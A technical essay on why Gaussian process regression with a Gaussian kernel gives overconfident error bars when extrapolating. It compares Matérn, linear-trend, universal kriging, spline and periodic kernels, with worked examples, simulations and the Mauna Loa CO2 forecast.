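The standard deviation of a Gaussian process returns to its prior value many length-scales from the data, but one unit past the data, the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 10 gives a standard deviation of 0.0024. A common argument for Gaussian process regression is that it indicates where its predictions are uncertain. scikit-learn's guide says that it provides "reasonable confidence bounds on the prediction". A textbook treatment, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026),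 describes the posterior as concentrating on functions that agree with the observations "while maintaining calibrated uncertainty elsewhere".

Whether that is too small depends on what the function does next. The table compares three kernels at x = 3, all with ℓ = 10 and height 1. The last two columns give the prediction error divided by the stated standard deviation, first if the function continues along the line to 3 and then if it levels off at 2.

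| Kernel | Prediction at x = 3 | Standard deviation | Error if the line continues | Error if it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn-1/2 | 1.81 | 0.43 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Matérn-3/2 | 2.71 | 0.096 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Gaussian | 2.97 | 0.0024 | 12.4 | 402 |

None of the three kernels does well if the line continues, because a slope of 1 is implausible under a prior with height 1 and ℓ = 10. Users normally adjust the height to the data. For the Gaussian kernel, a height of 34 makes the data most probable and multiplies the standard deviation by 5.8. The error is then about two standard deviations if the line continues, which is tolerable, but still 69 standard deviations if the function levels off.

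### Why a small patch of data settles everything

Karvonen and Oates (2026) argue in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* that this overconfidence follows from a single property of the kernel, which is that the functions it makes available are analytic (their Taylor series converge to them). The values of such a function on any interval determine it everywhere. Someone who models a quantity with a Gaussian kernel therefore assumes, often unintentionally, that exact knowledge of it in a small region would determine it everywhere. The posterior variance is computed on that assumption, so it shrinks everywhere as data accumulate in one place.

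Their first theorem says how fast. Take n noise-free measurements anywhere in an interval of length L. The posterior variance is then at most

2 · (2L²/ℓ²)ⁿ / n!

at every point of the interval. The proof starts from the worst-case reading of the standard deviation, as the largest error on a function of norm at most 1. No other weighted sum of the measurements does better than the posterior mean, so ordinary polynomial interpolation supplies an upper limit. Its error is the function's n-th derivative at some point, divided by n! and multiplied by the distances from x to the n data points, a product of at most Lⁿ. A norm of at most 1 keeps the n-th derivative below √(1·3·5 ⋯ (2n − 1))/ℓⁿ. Squaring and simplifying gives the bound.

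The factorial eventually outgrows any power, and the formula does not depend on where the points are. With a hundred exact measurements on an interval four length-scales long, the standard deviation is below 0.0003 throughout the interval, even if all the measurements lie in its first hundredth.

The series for f shows this more exactly when the measurements are bunched tightly around zero. Then n exact measurements amount to knowing the function and its first n − 1 derivatives, which fixes z₀ to zₙ₋₁ but not the rest. The variance at x comes from the remaining terms and equals the probability that a Poisson variable with mean (x/ℓ)² is n or more. With ten points, the standard deviation is 0.0003 at one length-scale from the cluster, 0.09 at two, 0.64 at three and 0.98 at four. It becomes large at roughly √n length-scales, so the distance that counts as "far from the data" grows with the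 number of points. For a hundred exact points in a tight cluster, it is more than ten length-scales.

For inputs in several dimensions, Karvonen and Oates prove a similar bound when the measurements include a grid, with n replaced by the number of points along each side of the grid. A further theorem requires no grid and allows noise. Under this theorem, the variance tends to zero on every bounded set if the measurement points become dense in any region, however small, but the theorem gives no rate. In two or more dimensions, if every measurement lies on a curve such as a line or a circle (in general, the zero set of a polynomial), the variance at points off the curve does not tend to zero.

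Their main illustration uses the square [−2, 2]², with noise-free measurements on a grid that covers only the corner [1, 2]² and a length-scale of 2. With Matérn-1/2 and Matérn-3/2 kernels, the variance rises quickly outside the corner. With the Gaussian kernel, it is essentially zero on the neighbouring square [0, 1]² and much smaller than the Matérn variances over the rest of the domain. Adding more points to the same corner shrinks the Gaussian kernel's variance everywhere. The opposite corner is only about two length-scales from the nearest measurement, which favours confident predictions, but the Matérn kernels don't give them at the same length-scale.

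Matérn kernels avoid the problem because their function spaces contain bumps, functions that are zero everywhere except near one point. If the nearest measurement to x is at distance δ, a bump of width δ around x is zero at every measurement. The data therefore cannot rule it out, and its height sets a lower limit on the uncertainty at x. Karvonen and Oates show that the Matérn variance is at least a constant times δ²ᵛ (for δ up to 1), no matter how many measurements are taken elsewhere. The Gaussian kernel's space has no such bumps because its functions are analytic.

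Kernels whose spectral density falls exponentially or faster behave like the Gaussian in this respect, while those with polynomial decay, such as the Matérn family, do not. Between these classes are kernels with spectral density exp(−ρ|ω|^η), where η is between 0 and 1, which Karvonen and Oates call Gevrey kernels. Their random functions have derivatives of every order, yet the variance vanishes only near the data, so infinite smoothness alone does not make the variance vanish farther away.

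### Numerical failure, nuggets and noise

A tiny posterior variance also makes the kernel matrix hard to invert accurately. A matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, measures how much computing with the matrix can magnify rounding errors. Karvonen and Oates prove that adding a measurement at a new point gives a matrix whose condition number is at least the prior variance divided by the posterior variance at that point. The condition number is large when the existing data determine the new value almost exactly, because the new row of the matrix is then almost a linear combination of the old ones.

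For equally spaced points on [0, 1] and ℓ = 2, the condition number exceeds 10¹⁶ with only eight points, too high for double-precision arithmetic to handle without losing significant accuracy. With 21 points, its theoretical lower bound is about 1.28 × 10²⁴. The Matérn kernels in the same test are much less affected.

Driscoll and Fornberg drew a different lesson from the same difficulty. In their view, predicting from the data is a well-behaved calculation, and the trouble comes from computing the coefficients as an intermediate step, so a better algorithm might avoid it. That is fair for predictions between the data points, but outside them the prediction itself can be sensitive to the data, as in the example where changing one output by 0.1 moved the prediction by 3.

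In practice people add a nugget. Karvonen and Oates report that the library GPyTorch uses 10⁻⁶ by default, and they object that this changes the model merely to make an arbitrary kernel computable. The change does make the error bars less extreme. Higher powers in the series affect the measurements less and less, and the nugget masks effects below a certain size. With a hundred points spread over one length-scale and a nugget of 10⁻⁶, only the first five or six coefficients have a detectable effect, so the error bar widens a little over two length-scales out, compared with about ten without the nugget.

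Real noise has a stronger effect. If we assume a noise standard deviation of 0.1 in the three-point example with ℓ = 10, the predictive standard deviation at x = 3 rises from 0.0024 to 0.13. The prediction also drops from 2.97 to 2.29, because the prior now pulls the slope down to about two thirds of its measured value. If the true function is the line, that slope is too small, and the prediction is about 5.5 standard deviations off even with the wider error bar. Karvonen and Oates accept that the Gaussian kernel is "far less dangerous" with noisy data than with exact data.

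### Estimating the length-scale

Most users fit ℓ to the data, usually by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed outputs. Karvonen and Oates argue that this can't remove the overconfidence. A shorter length-scale makes the variance shrink more slowly, but it does so across the whole domain, and in their example ℓ falls roughly like 1/√n. That rate isn't enough because, by the Poisson formula, the error bar widens at a distance of about √n·ℓ, which then stays the same as n grows.

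Their conclusion is too general, though. If the length-scale shrinks faster, in proportion to the spacing between neighbouring points, the standard deviation outside the data returns to its prior value, but the prediction also drops back to the constant almost at the edge of the data. Duvenaud explains that in practice a single kink or small wiggle can force the fitted length-scale to be short everywhere, and that a length-scale that keeps shrinking as data arrive is a sign of the wrong kernel.

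Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, studied a slightly modified Gaussian kernel with noisy data and its scale chosen by marginal likelihood. For a large and representative class of true functions, the resulting credible sets (the regions meant to contain the function with a stated probability) were overconfident and misleading. Widening the sets by a logarithmic factor, or adding a logarithmic term to the estimator, makes the uncertainty reliable if the true function meets some additional conditions. Their simulations showed both the overconfidence and its correction in small samples of regression and classification data.

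The fitted length-scale can also be too long. Suppose the prior mean is zero and two exact measurements both equal 5. Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, prove that for Matérn-type kernels the most likely length-scale is then infinite, and the fitted model predicts 5 everywhere with no uncertainty. The same happens whenever the data differ from the prior mean by a constant. Including a nugget generally prevents this, though in their numerical tests a large enough nugget again produced an infinite estimate.

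Matérn kernels can be overconfident too when the true function's smoothness differs from what was assumed. Karvonen and Oates consider this much milder, and say that fitting the kernel's parameters often corrects it. In *Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation*, Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020) call a model asymptotically honest if its error bars shrink at the same rate as its true errors as data accumulate. They warn that this weak requirement does not guarantee trustworthy error bars for any particular number of points.

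### The case for the Gaussian kernel, and the alternatives

Karvonen and Oates also explain why people like the Gaussian kernel. Its formula is simple, and its derivatives and many of its integrals are easy to work out. Under mild conditions, it is the only kernel that depends on distance alone and is also a product of one-dimensional kernels, one for each input. It also works well in other tasks. For example, support vector machines that use it with a suitably chosen length-scale learn functions of limited smoothness at close to the best possible rate. Karvonen and Oates accept that it often works in regression too, but they oppose its use as a default, which scikit-learn and other packages encourage.

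*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* defends the Gaussian kernel more directly, arguing that it remains the right default when the target is smooth and that Matérn-3/2 is better for the kinked functions common in economic models. If a function is analytic, as the output of some computer simulations is, a small error bar outside the data may be justified, and a kernel that doesn't use local information discards something useful. But a finite set of measurements is compatible with both an analytic function and one that changes course just past the last point. In the three-point example, the data are the same in both cases, but the error is 2 standard deviations in one and 69 in the other.

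Karvonen and Oates recommend a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or 5/2 as a default for users without strong prior information. For functions known to have derivatives of every order, they suggest Gevrey kernels or inverse multiquadrics, whose spectral density falls only just fast enough to make them analytic. All these kernels are stationary, and Karvonen and Oates add in a footnote that choosing a stationary kernel is probably not reasonable in the first place. A Matérn kernel gives a wider error bar just outside the data, but its prediction still returns to the prior mean.

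## What does a linear term in the kernel change?

Adding a linear kernel to the Gaussian one stops the prediction from returning to a constant. The combined kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²) + s² x x′

It is the covariance of a function with two independent parts: a straight line through the origin, whose slope has prior variance s², and a smooth deviation from that line. The prediction is still a weighted sum of slices, and each slice now contains a bump and a line. Collecting the lines gives

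f̄(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/2ℓ²) + βx, where β = s² Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ

Many length-scales from the data, the bumps have died away and only the line βx is left.

### The slope and its error bar

Let K be the Gaussian kernel matrix and t the column of training inputs. For noise-free data, the equations for the weights read Kα + βt = y, so the Gaussian part fits whatever the line leaves over. Solving them as for the estimated offset, with t in place of the column of ones, gives

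β = tᵀK⁻¹y / (tᵀK⁻¹t + 1/s²)

In the three-point example the outputs equal the inputs, so with ℓ = 1 both tᵀK⁻¹y and tᵀK⁻¹t are 4.09. With s = 1 the slope is 4.09/5.09, or 0.803. The prediction is then 0.803 times the line y = x plus 0.197 times the prediction from the Gaussian kernel alone.

| x | Gaussian alone | Its standard deviation | Gaussian + linear | Its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
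| 3 | 1.27 | 0.72 | 2.66 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.985 | 3.27 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 4.02 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 8.03 | 4.54 |

The data rise by one unit per step, but the slope is only 0.803 because the smooth deviation can also account for some of the rise. Duvenaud gives the formula for splitting the posterior of a sum of kernels into its parts. At x = 2, where the measured value is 2, the line contributes 1.61 and the smooth deviation 0.39, each with a standard deviation of 0.89. The measurement fixes their sum exactly but leaves the split very uncertain. The split hardly affects predictions near the data, but far away only the line contributes to them.

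The division also depends on s. The slope is 0.04 with s = 0.1, 0.51 with s = 0.5, 0.97 with s = 3 and 0.998 with s = 10. All these kernels reproduce the three points exactly. Their predictions lie between 1.50 and 1.66 at x = 1.5, but range from 0.4 to almost 10 at x = 10.

For the variance, let g(x) = kₓᵀK⁻¹t, which is what the Gaussian kernel alone would predict from the values of the line y = x at the training inputs. Then

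v(x) = v_G(x) + (x − g(x))² / (tᵀK⁻¹t + 1/s²)

where v_G is the variance of the Gaussian kernel alone. Far away g(x) vanishes and v_G settles at 1, so the variance grows with the square of x. The factor 1/(tᵀK⁻¹t + 1/s²) is the posterior variance of the slope. It is 0.197 here, which gives the slope a standard deviation of 0.44.

In ordinary linear regression the error bar also widens away from the data, but Cho, Kim and Hazlett (2024) point out in *Inference at the data's edge* that its width depends only on how far x lies from the average input. A point surrounded by measurements can therefore get the same error bar as one with none nearby. With the combined kernel, both terms of v(x) are zero at a noise-free measurement, wherever it lies.

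### Universal kriging

The linear kernel forces its line through the origin, which can reverse a trend as well as flatten it. Suppose the three outputs are 10, 9 and 8. With s = 1 the slope is +2.69, and the predictions at x = 3, 4 and 5 are 9.2, 11.0 and 13.4. The slope is positive because a line through the origin must rise to get near 10, and the Gaussian part makes up the difference at the data points. Adding a constant kernel with a very large variance gives the line a free intercept, and the slope becomes −0.70. If s also grows without bound, the slope approaches −1.

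The limit in which both variances are infinite has a name in geostatistics, universal kriging. Statisticians also call it regression with explicit basis functions. The analyst lists some fixed functions h(x), here 1 and x, and models the data as a weighted sum of them plus a Gaussian process. *Regression* traces the idea to Blight and Ott, who in 1975 used a Gaussian process for the residuals of a polynomial regression, and takes the treatment of the unknown coefficients from O'Hagan's 1978 work. Put the values of h at the training inputs in the rows of a matrix H. The coefficients are then the β̂ that minimises

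(y − Hβ)ᵀK⁻¹(y − Hβ)

and the prediction is

f̄(x) = h(x)ᵀβ̂ + kₓᵀK⁻¹(y − Hβ̂)

This way of choosing β̂ is usually called generalised least squares. Ordinary least squares adds up the squared residuals as if they were independent, whereas generalised least squares uses the matrix K⁻¹ to account for their correlations. With a Matérn-1/2 kernel, for instance, two measurements a tenth of a length-scale apart get about the same combined weight in the estimated offset as one measurement far from both.

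If the deviations at different places are uncorrelated, so that K is a multiple of the identity matrix, universal kriging with polynomial terms reduces to trend surface analysis, the older practice of fitting a polynomial to a map by ordinary least squares (Marcotte and David, 1988, *Trend surface analysis as a special case of IRF-k kriging*).

The user does not need to compute the trend, because the universal kriging equations give the prediction directly (*ETL 1110-1-175*, US Army Corps of Engineers). The same technical letter notes that the basis for the trend can include variables other than the coordinates, such as the thickness of an aquifer.

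For the original outputs 0, 1 and 2, universal kriging predicts exactly 3, 4 and 5 at x = 3, 4 and 5, with a standard deviation of 2.9 at x = 5. The estimated slope is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.66. This uncertainty is large because the three points span only two length-scales, which makes it hard to distinguish a trend from a smooth deviation of height 1.

The basis can also include x², x³ and higher powers, which correspond to products of linear kernels. Far from the data, the highest power outgrows the others and determines the prediction's shape, however small its coefficient. The standard deviation grows at the same rate, for example as x² when the highest power is x².

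### Multiplying instead of adding

Replace the plus sign with a multiplication sign, and the kernel becomes s² x x′ exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²). Its prediction is

f̄(x) = s²x · Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/2ℓ²)

Multiplying the linear and Gaussian kernels makes the prediction return to zero away from the data, because the Gaussian factor shrinks much faster than the factor x grows. The prior variance is s²x², and far away the data no longer reduce it. With ℓ = 1 and s = 1, the product predicts 1.39, 0.36 and 0.04 at x = 3, 4 and 5, with standard deviations of 2.22, 3.95 and 5.00. On the same data, the sum of the two kernels predicts 4.02 at x = 5, with a standard deviation of 2.42.

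Rasmussen and Williams describe a proposal by O'Hagan that explains the difference between the product and sum kernels. He let the slope vary with x by writing f(x) = x·w(x), where w(x) is a Gaussian process. If w has a Gaussian covariance, f has the product kernel. The measurements at x = 1 and 2 show a local slope of 1, but a few length-scales away the predicted slope returns to its prior mean of zero. The sum kernel has a single slope for all inputs, so a measurement anywhere helps estimate the slope everywhere. Adding the linear kernel to the product lets the slope vary around a constant average.

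Duvenaud compares adding kernels to a logical OR and multiplying them to an AND, because a sum is large if either kernel is large and a product only if both are. Outside the data, a component of a sum therefore persists if its own slices persist, while a single factor that decays fast enough makes the whole product decay. With a periodic kernel times a Gaussian one, the predictions oscillate for a while and then decay to zero. With a periodic kernel times a linear one, the oscillations keep growing. For example, with period 4 and ℓ = 1, the predictions are 5 and 6 at x = 5 and 6, then drop to 2.6 and 2.9 at x = 7 and 8, and the same pattern repeats on a larger scale as x increases.

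### Brownian motion and splines

Some kernels extrapolate from the data without an explicit trend term. Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, starts at f(0) = 0 and has the covariance min(x, x′) for positive inputs. The slice at a training input xᵢ is min(x, xᵢ), which rises linearly up to xᵢ and is flat after that. Past the last training point every slice is flat, so the prediction, a weighted sum of slices, stays at the last fitted value even though the prior mean is zero everywhere. In the example it stays at 2, and its standard deviation is √(x − 2), which is 1.73 at x = 5.

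The penalty for this kernel, the integral of f′(x)², leads to the same result. *Differential equations, splines and Gaussian processes* (2021) solves a spline problem with this penalty using Brownian covariances. Where no data constrain the curve, zero slope minimizes the penalty. If the penalty is the integral of f″(x)² instead, zero curvature minimizes it, so the curve continues as a straight line.

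The second penalty defines the cubic smoothing spline, the curve that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

Kasy (2025), in *Foundations of machine learning*, gives the matching kernel, which is the covariance of Brownian motion integrated once:

k(x, x′) = x x′²/2 − x′³/6 for x′ ≤ x

With x′ fixed at a training input and x beyond it, this kernel is a straight line in x. The penalty is zero for straight lines, so the prior must leave them unconstrained. Kasy adds an intercept and a slope and lets their prior variances go to infinity, which makes the posterior mean the smoothing spline. According to *On algorithms for generalised smoothing splines*, Wahba first obtained the spline as such a limit, and an advantage of the probabilistic version is that it gives confidence intervals. The lecture notes *Interpolating Splines* define a natural spline as one whose higher derivatives vanish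 beyond the outermost data points, so a natural linear spline is constant there and a natural cubic spline continues as a straight line.

These methods agree on the three example points but differ in how much their predictions change when the data change slightly. The next table shows the prediction at x = 10, first with the original outputs and then with the third output changed from 2 to 2.1. The intercept, slope and quadratic terms all have infinite prior variance, and ℓ = 1.

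| Model | Third output 2 | Third output 2.1 | Far away, the standard deviation grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | a constant |
| Brownian motion | 2 | 2.1 | the square root of the distance |
| Gaussian + intercept + slope | 10 | 10.5 | the distance |
| Cubic spline | 10 | 11.1 | the distance to the power 3/2 |
| Gaussian + intercept + slope + quadratic | 10 | 14.5 | the square of the distance |

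The spline reacts about twice as strongly as universal kriging because it continues the slope at the last point, now 1.125, while universal kriging uses one slope for the whole dataset, 1.05.

### Inside the data, the trend hardly matters

The universal kriging prediction with a single slope β can also be written as the Gaussian-kernel prediction plus β(x − g(x)), where g(x) is the Gaussian kernel's reconstruction of the line y = x from its values at the data points. The trend affects the prediction only through the reconstruction error x − g(x). In the example, this error is small between the data points (−0.16 at x = 1.5) but is 4.98 at x = 5.

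Geostatisticians found the same thing in practice. Rossi (1989), in *Simplifying The Practice Of Kriging In Presence Of Trends*, argues that modelling the trend is useful only for locations beyond the range of influence of the neighbouring data. His test case was a public dataset on a coal seam whose thickness increases towards the north-west corner of the region. He estimated the thickness at places within the sampled area, once with universal kriging and once with ordinary kriging, which assumes an unknown constant mean. Although the trend was real, modelling it did not improve the estimates, and Rossi recommends the simpler method for interpolation. In the same year A. G. Journel and Rossi took up the question in a paper called *When Do We Need A Trend Model?*

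Rossi later repeated the advice on a geostatistics mailing list, with some conditions. Data should surround the location, particularly in the direction of the trend, and each estimate should use only a fairly small neighbourhood of points. The small neighbourhood explains part of the result, because ordinary kriging re-estimates the constant in each neighbourhood and so the constant follows the trend.

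Edzer Pebesma agreed with Rossi where data are abundant, but thought it a waste to ignore the trend where data are sparse or the trend is strong. He also singled out trends that depend on an external variable, such as the effect of altitude on annual mean temperature in the mountains. A summit surrounded by valley weather stations is inside the data on the map but outside them in altitude, because no station is that high.

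One coal seam is limited evidence, but the formula gives the same answer for any smooth kernel and reasonably dense data. Current mining software is consistent with this. Maptek's *GridCalc Trend*, a manual page on modelling seams, describes trends as particularly useful for extrapolating beyond the data. The software fits a linear, parabolic or third-order surface, models the residuals and adds them back to the surface.

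### Forecasts after an event

Social scientists often need predictions at or past the edge of the data. To estimate the effect of a law or a court ruling, they forecast what would have happened without it and subtract the forecast from what did happen. Cho and colleagues at UCLA recommend Gaussian process regression for such tasks.

Most of their numerical tests use the Gaussian kernel alone. In one, the treated group has inputs from −3 to 1 and the control group from −2 to 3, so estimating the treatment effect across the full range requires extrapolating both groups. The true effect was always 3. Over 1,000 simulations with 500 observations each, their estimate of the average effect had a root-mean-square error 76% as large as a linear model's and 89% as large as that of BART, a method based on sums of decision trees. The 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time where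 the groups overlapped and more often where they did not, so they were conservative there.

The simulation favours the method, though, because each true function was a sum of ten Gaussian bumps with centres between −3 and 3, which is the type of function the Gaussian kernel produces. Data with a lasting trend would have been a harder test.

Two other tests concern predictions at the edge of the data. In a regression discontinuity study, a cutoff decides who receives a treatment, and the analyst compares the predictions from the two sides at the cutoff. In simulations with 500 observations where the outcome was unrelated to the input, the Gaussian process intervals contained the true effect 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 91% to 94% for the standard package rdrobust. With 100 observations, the Gaussian process error was about half that of rdrobust. These simulations favor a kernel that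 returns to the mean, because the true relationship is flat. In a further simulation where the outcome did depend on the input, the intervals still contained the true effect slightly more often than they should, and the errors were similar to those of rdrobust.

The paper also compares the method with kernel ridge regression using conventional standard errors, which take the fitted curve as given. Both methods return to the mean, but the conventional error band shrinks as the prediction does so, because every curve of that form ends up at the mean and the band measures only how much those curves differ.

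For time series, Cho and colleagues advise against letting predictions return to the mean, and they add a linear and a periodic kernel to the Gaussian one. Their example is the 2008 Supreme Court ruling in *District of Columbia v. Heller*, which struck down Washington's handgun ban. They trained the model on seven years of monthly background checks for handgun purchases per 100,000 people and forecast the year after the ruling. In Washington, the checks rose far above the forecast. The rise began before Barack Obama's election in November 2008, which is the most obvious alternative explanation.

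For Vermont, the conclusion depended on the kernel. With the linear term, many observations over the four years after the ruling fell outside the forecast interval. With a quadratic term instead, the interval widened so much that the observations no longer contradicted the forecast. The data before the ruling could not settle whether growth would be linear or quadratic, so the paper treats that choice as a causal assumption from outside the data. The Washington result looks robust because the jump was large, but the Vermont result depends on assuming linear growth, which the method cannot establish on its own.

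### When the line is wrong

The fitted slope can reflect a passing fluctuation instead of a trend. The carbon dioxide concentration at Mauna Loa rises from year to year but falls every summer because northern plants absorb the gas. A Gaussian-plus-linear model with a short length-scale, fitted only to measurements from June to September, would forecast a steady decline. Cho and colleagues' periodic term guards against this error only if the series covers several cycles.

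Data often cannot show whether a rise comes from a trend or from correlated errors. ArcGIS's *Understanding how to remove trends from the data*, a help page for mapping software, plots two simulated datasets together, one with a constant mean and correlated errors and the other with a quadratic trend and independent errors. The two are hard to tell apart. The page recommends keeping ordinary kriging unless there are strong reasons to remove a trend, because extra parameters make the model less precise, and a quadratic surface in two dimensions adds five.

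The three-point example shows when the advice is right. Suppose the true function is the sum of a constant, a line of slope b, and a random deviation drawn from a Gaussian process with the Gaussian kernel and ℓ = 1. From measurements at 0, 1 and 2, universal kriging estimates the slope as half the difference between the last and first outputs. Because of the random deviation, the estimate's error has standard deviation √((1 − e⁻²)/2), or about 0.66.

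Far from the data, the error of ordinary kriging grows by the true slope b per unit of distance, and the error of universal kriging grows by the difference between the estimated slope and b. Universal kriging is therefore closer to the truth whenever its estimated slope has the right sign and is less than twice b. This happens 87% of the time if b is 1, but only 35% of the time if b is 0.3, when the estimated slope has the wrong sign in 32% of cases. The two methods have the same mean squared error when b is 0.66, the standard error of the estimated slope.

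A longer record lowers that threshold. With 21 measurements one unit apart, the standard error is at most 0.054, so the trend model improves predictions even for gentle slopes. A finite s gives predictions between those of the two methods, because it shrinks the estimated slope towards zero.

This comparison assumes that the analyst knows how far the deviations correlate. If the analyst instead treats the deviations in 201 measurements over the same 20 units as independent noise, ordinary least squares gives a standard error of 0.012 for the slope, when the actual figure is about 0.057. A slope that looks well established can therefore come entirely from correlated fluctuations.

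A linear term can also predict physically impossible values. If a seam thins towards the edge of the survey, its predicted thickness eventually becomes negative. *Transformation of Residuals to Avoid Artifacts in Geostatistical Modelling with a Trend* (2004) reports that modelling the residuals separately from the trend can produce ore grades below zero or ratios above 1, and proposes transforming the residuals in a way that depends on the trend. Modelling the logarithm of the quantity also keeps it positive, but a straight line in the logarithm is an exponential in the original units, so a rising trend grows ever faster. A line also has no highest point, which matters when someone uses the prediction to choose the best input.

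A forecast that returns to the mean usually stays within such limits. But if the true function keeps rising, the error of this forecast also grows without limit, while its error bar does not. With b = 1, ordinary kriging is wrong by about 10 at ten units from the middle point and gives a standard deviation of 1.25, so the error is eight standard deviations. If the true function has no trend, universal kriging has a typical error of 6.7 at the same place, but its standard deviation is also 6.7. An analyst who subtracts a fitted line and then models the residuals as if the line were known loses this match between error and standard deviation, because the standard deviation far from the data settles at 1 again, around a line that may slope the wrong way.

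## Can the training data show which kernel extrapolates correctly?

Kernels that fit the same data equally well can give very different forecasts, as in the three-point example. There, the predictions from all four kernels pass exactly through the three points. The next table adds how probable the data are under each kernel.

| Kernel | Probability of the data, relative to the highest | x = 1.5 | x = 10 | x = 30 |
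|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ℓ = 1 | 0.29 | 1.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian, ℓ = 10 | 0.97 | 1.50 | 6.98 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian, ℓ = 100 | 1 | 1.50 | 9.96 | 28.8 |
| Periodic, p = 4, ℓ = 1 | 0.19 | 1.68 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The second column compares marginal likelihoods, the usual criterion for choosing a kernel, with each kernel's height set to the value that best suits the data. The Gaussian kernels with ℓ = 10 and ℓ = 100 differ by less than 3% on this criterion, but at x = 30 the prediction with ℓ = 10 has almost returned to zero, while the one with ℓ = 100 still follows the line. The same difficulty remains with hundreds of training points instead of three.

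### What the marginal likelihood measures

Before any data arrive, a Gaussian process gives a probability density to every possible set of outputs. The marginal likelihood is this density at the outputs that people actually observed. With a prior mean of zero, its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

where |K + σ²I| is the determinant of the matrix. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, reads the first term as the data fit and the second as a penalty for complexity. For outputs drawn from the model itself, the first term averages −n/2, and it falls well below that when the outputs are larger or rougher than the kernel makes plausible. The determinant is large when the kernel makes many different sets of outputs plausible. Such a kernel spreads its probability thinly, so any particular dataset gets little of it. For the three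 points, with ℓ = 1 and a height of 1, the three terms are −2.04, +0.53 and −2.76.

According to Rasmussen's slides, this built-in preference for simple explanations avoids overfitting. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) are more cautious in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, noting that the marginal likelihood can overfit and depends on the prior.

For extrapolation, the more useful way to write it is as a running series of predictions, which Williams (2006), in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, sets out:

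log p(y) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The model predicts each output from the ones before it, and its score is the sum of the log probabilities it gave to the observed outputs. For a monthly time series, every term is a forecast one month ahead. A kernel can do well on hundreds of such forecasts and still be wrong about the next thirty years, because no term measures a prediction far beyond the points before it.

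Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each output from all the others. Williams expects it to cope better when the model's assumptions are wrong, but it is no improvement for extrapolation, because in a time series every left-out point except the first and last has training points on both sides. A better test is to hold out the last part of a record and forecast it, though this checks the kernel only over distances up to the length of the held-out part.

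Williams also shows that the marginal likelihood can have several local maxima, each of which corresponds to a different interpretation of the data. Suppose someone fits a single Gaussian kernel plus noise to monthly carbon dioxide measurements. With a length-scale of a few months, the curve follows the seasonal swing, and the forecast drops back to the mean within about a year. With a length-scale of decades, the model treats the swing as noise, and the forecast continues the trend.

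### The Mauna Loa forecast

Rasmussen and Williams avoid this dilemma in their book by adding together several kernels, one for each kind of variation they expected in the Mauna Loa record. scikit-learn's *Gaussian process regression (GPR) on Mauna Loa CO2 data* lists their fitted values. The sizes in the table are standard deviations in parts per million (ppm).

| Component | Kernel | Fitted values | Contribution to the forecast |
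|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term trend | Gaussian | 66 ppm, ℓ = 67 years | Continues the rise for some decades, then returns to the mean |
| Seasonal cycle | Periodic (one year) × Gaussian | 2.4 ppm, decay over 90 years | Repeats the annual wave, slightly weaker each decade |
| Medium-term irregularities | Rational quadratic | 0.66 ppm, ℓ = 1.2 years | Almost nothing after a few years |
| Noise | Gaussian + independent noise | 0.18 ppm with ℓ = 7 weeks, and 0.19 ppm | Widens the error bar only |

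The rational quadratic kernel, (1 + r²/2αℓ²)^(−α), behaves like a mixture of Gaussian kernels with many length-scales, so a single component can cover both irregularities that last months and irregularities that last years. With the book's α of 0.78, the similarity between two points falls to 5% when they are ten years apart.

Beyond the first few years, then, only the trend and the seasonal cycle matter. The trend has a plain Gaussian kernel, which makes the curve smooth but does not require the concentration to rise, so the trend's direction comes from the data.

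The record covers about 45 years, which is shorter than the trend's fitted length-scale, so the data and the marginal likelihood determine that length-scale poorly. The next table compares the book's values with three later fits of the same type of kernel: the older scikit-learn page; its current version, *Forecasting of CO2 level on Mona Loa dataset using Gaussian process regression*; and Engels and Fonnesbeck's (2022) worked example in *Gaussian Process for CO2 at Mauna Loa*. The data in both scikit-learn versions stop in 2001, and those in the book and in Engels and Fonnesbeck stop at the end of 2003.

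| Fit | Length-scale of the trend | Decay time of the seasonal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen and Williams | 67 years | 90 years |
| scikit-learn, older page | 41.8 years | 180 years |
| scikit-learn, current page | 51.6 years | 91.5 years |
| Engels and Fonnesbeck | about 50 years | about 126 years |

All of these models match the measurements closely, but they differ by more than half on when the forecast should begin to lose the trend. Some of this difference comes from procedure, since Engels and Fonnesbeck put prior distributions on the length-scales.

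Engels and Fonnesbeck then tested the forecast by training on data before 2004 and predicting when the monthly average would first reach 400 ppm. It reached 400 ppm in May 2013, which was above the forecast's two-standard-deviation band. The upper edge of the band did not reach that level until May 2015. They suggest three causes: the prior mean of zero, growth faster than a straight line, and uncertainty that is too small because they used a single best value for each setting.

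Acceleration explains only part of the error. Rasmussen (2025), in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Growth Rate*, estimates that growth sped up by 0.034 ppm per year, each year, between 2002 and 2014. A straight line continued from the start of 2004 would have been about 1.5 ppm too low by May 2013, less than one year's growth. Even at the edge of its band, the model was further off than that, so its forecast was probably already rising more slowly than a line. The forecast went wrong after nine years, less than a fifth of the fitted length-scale.

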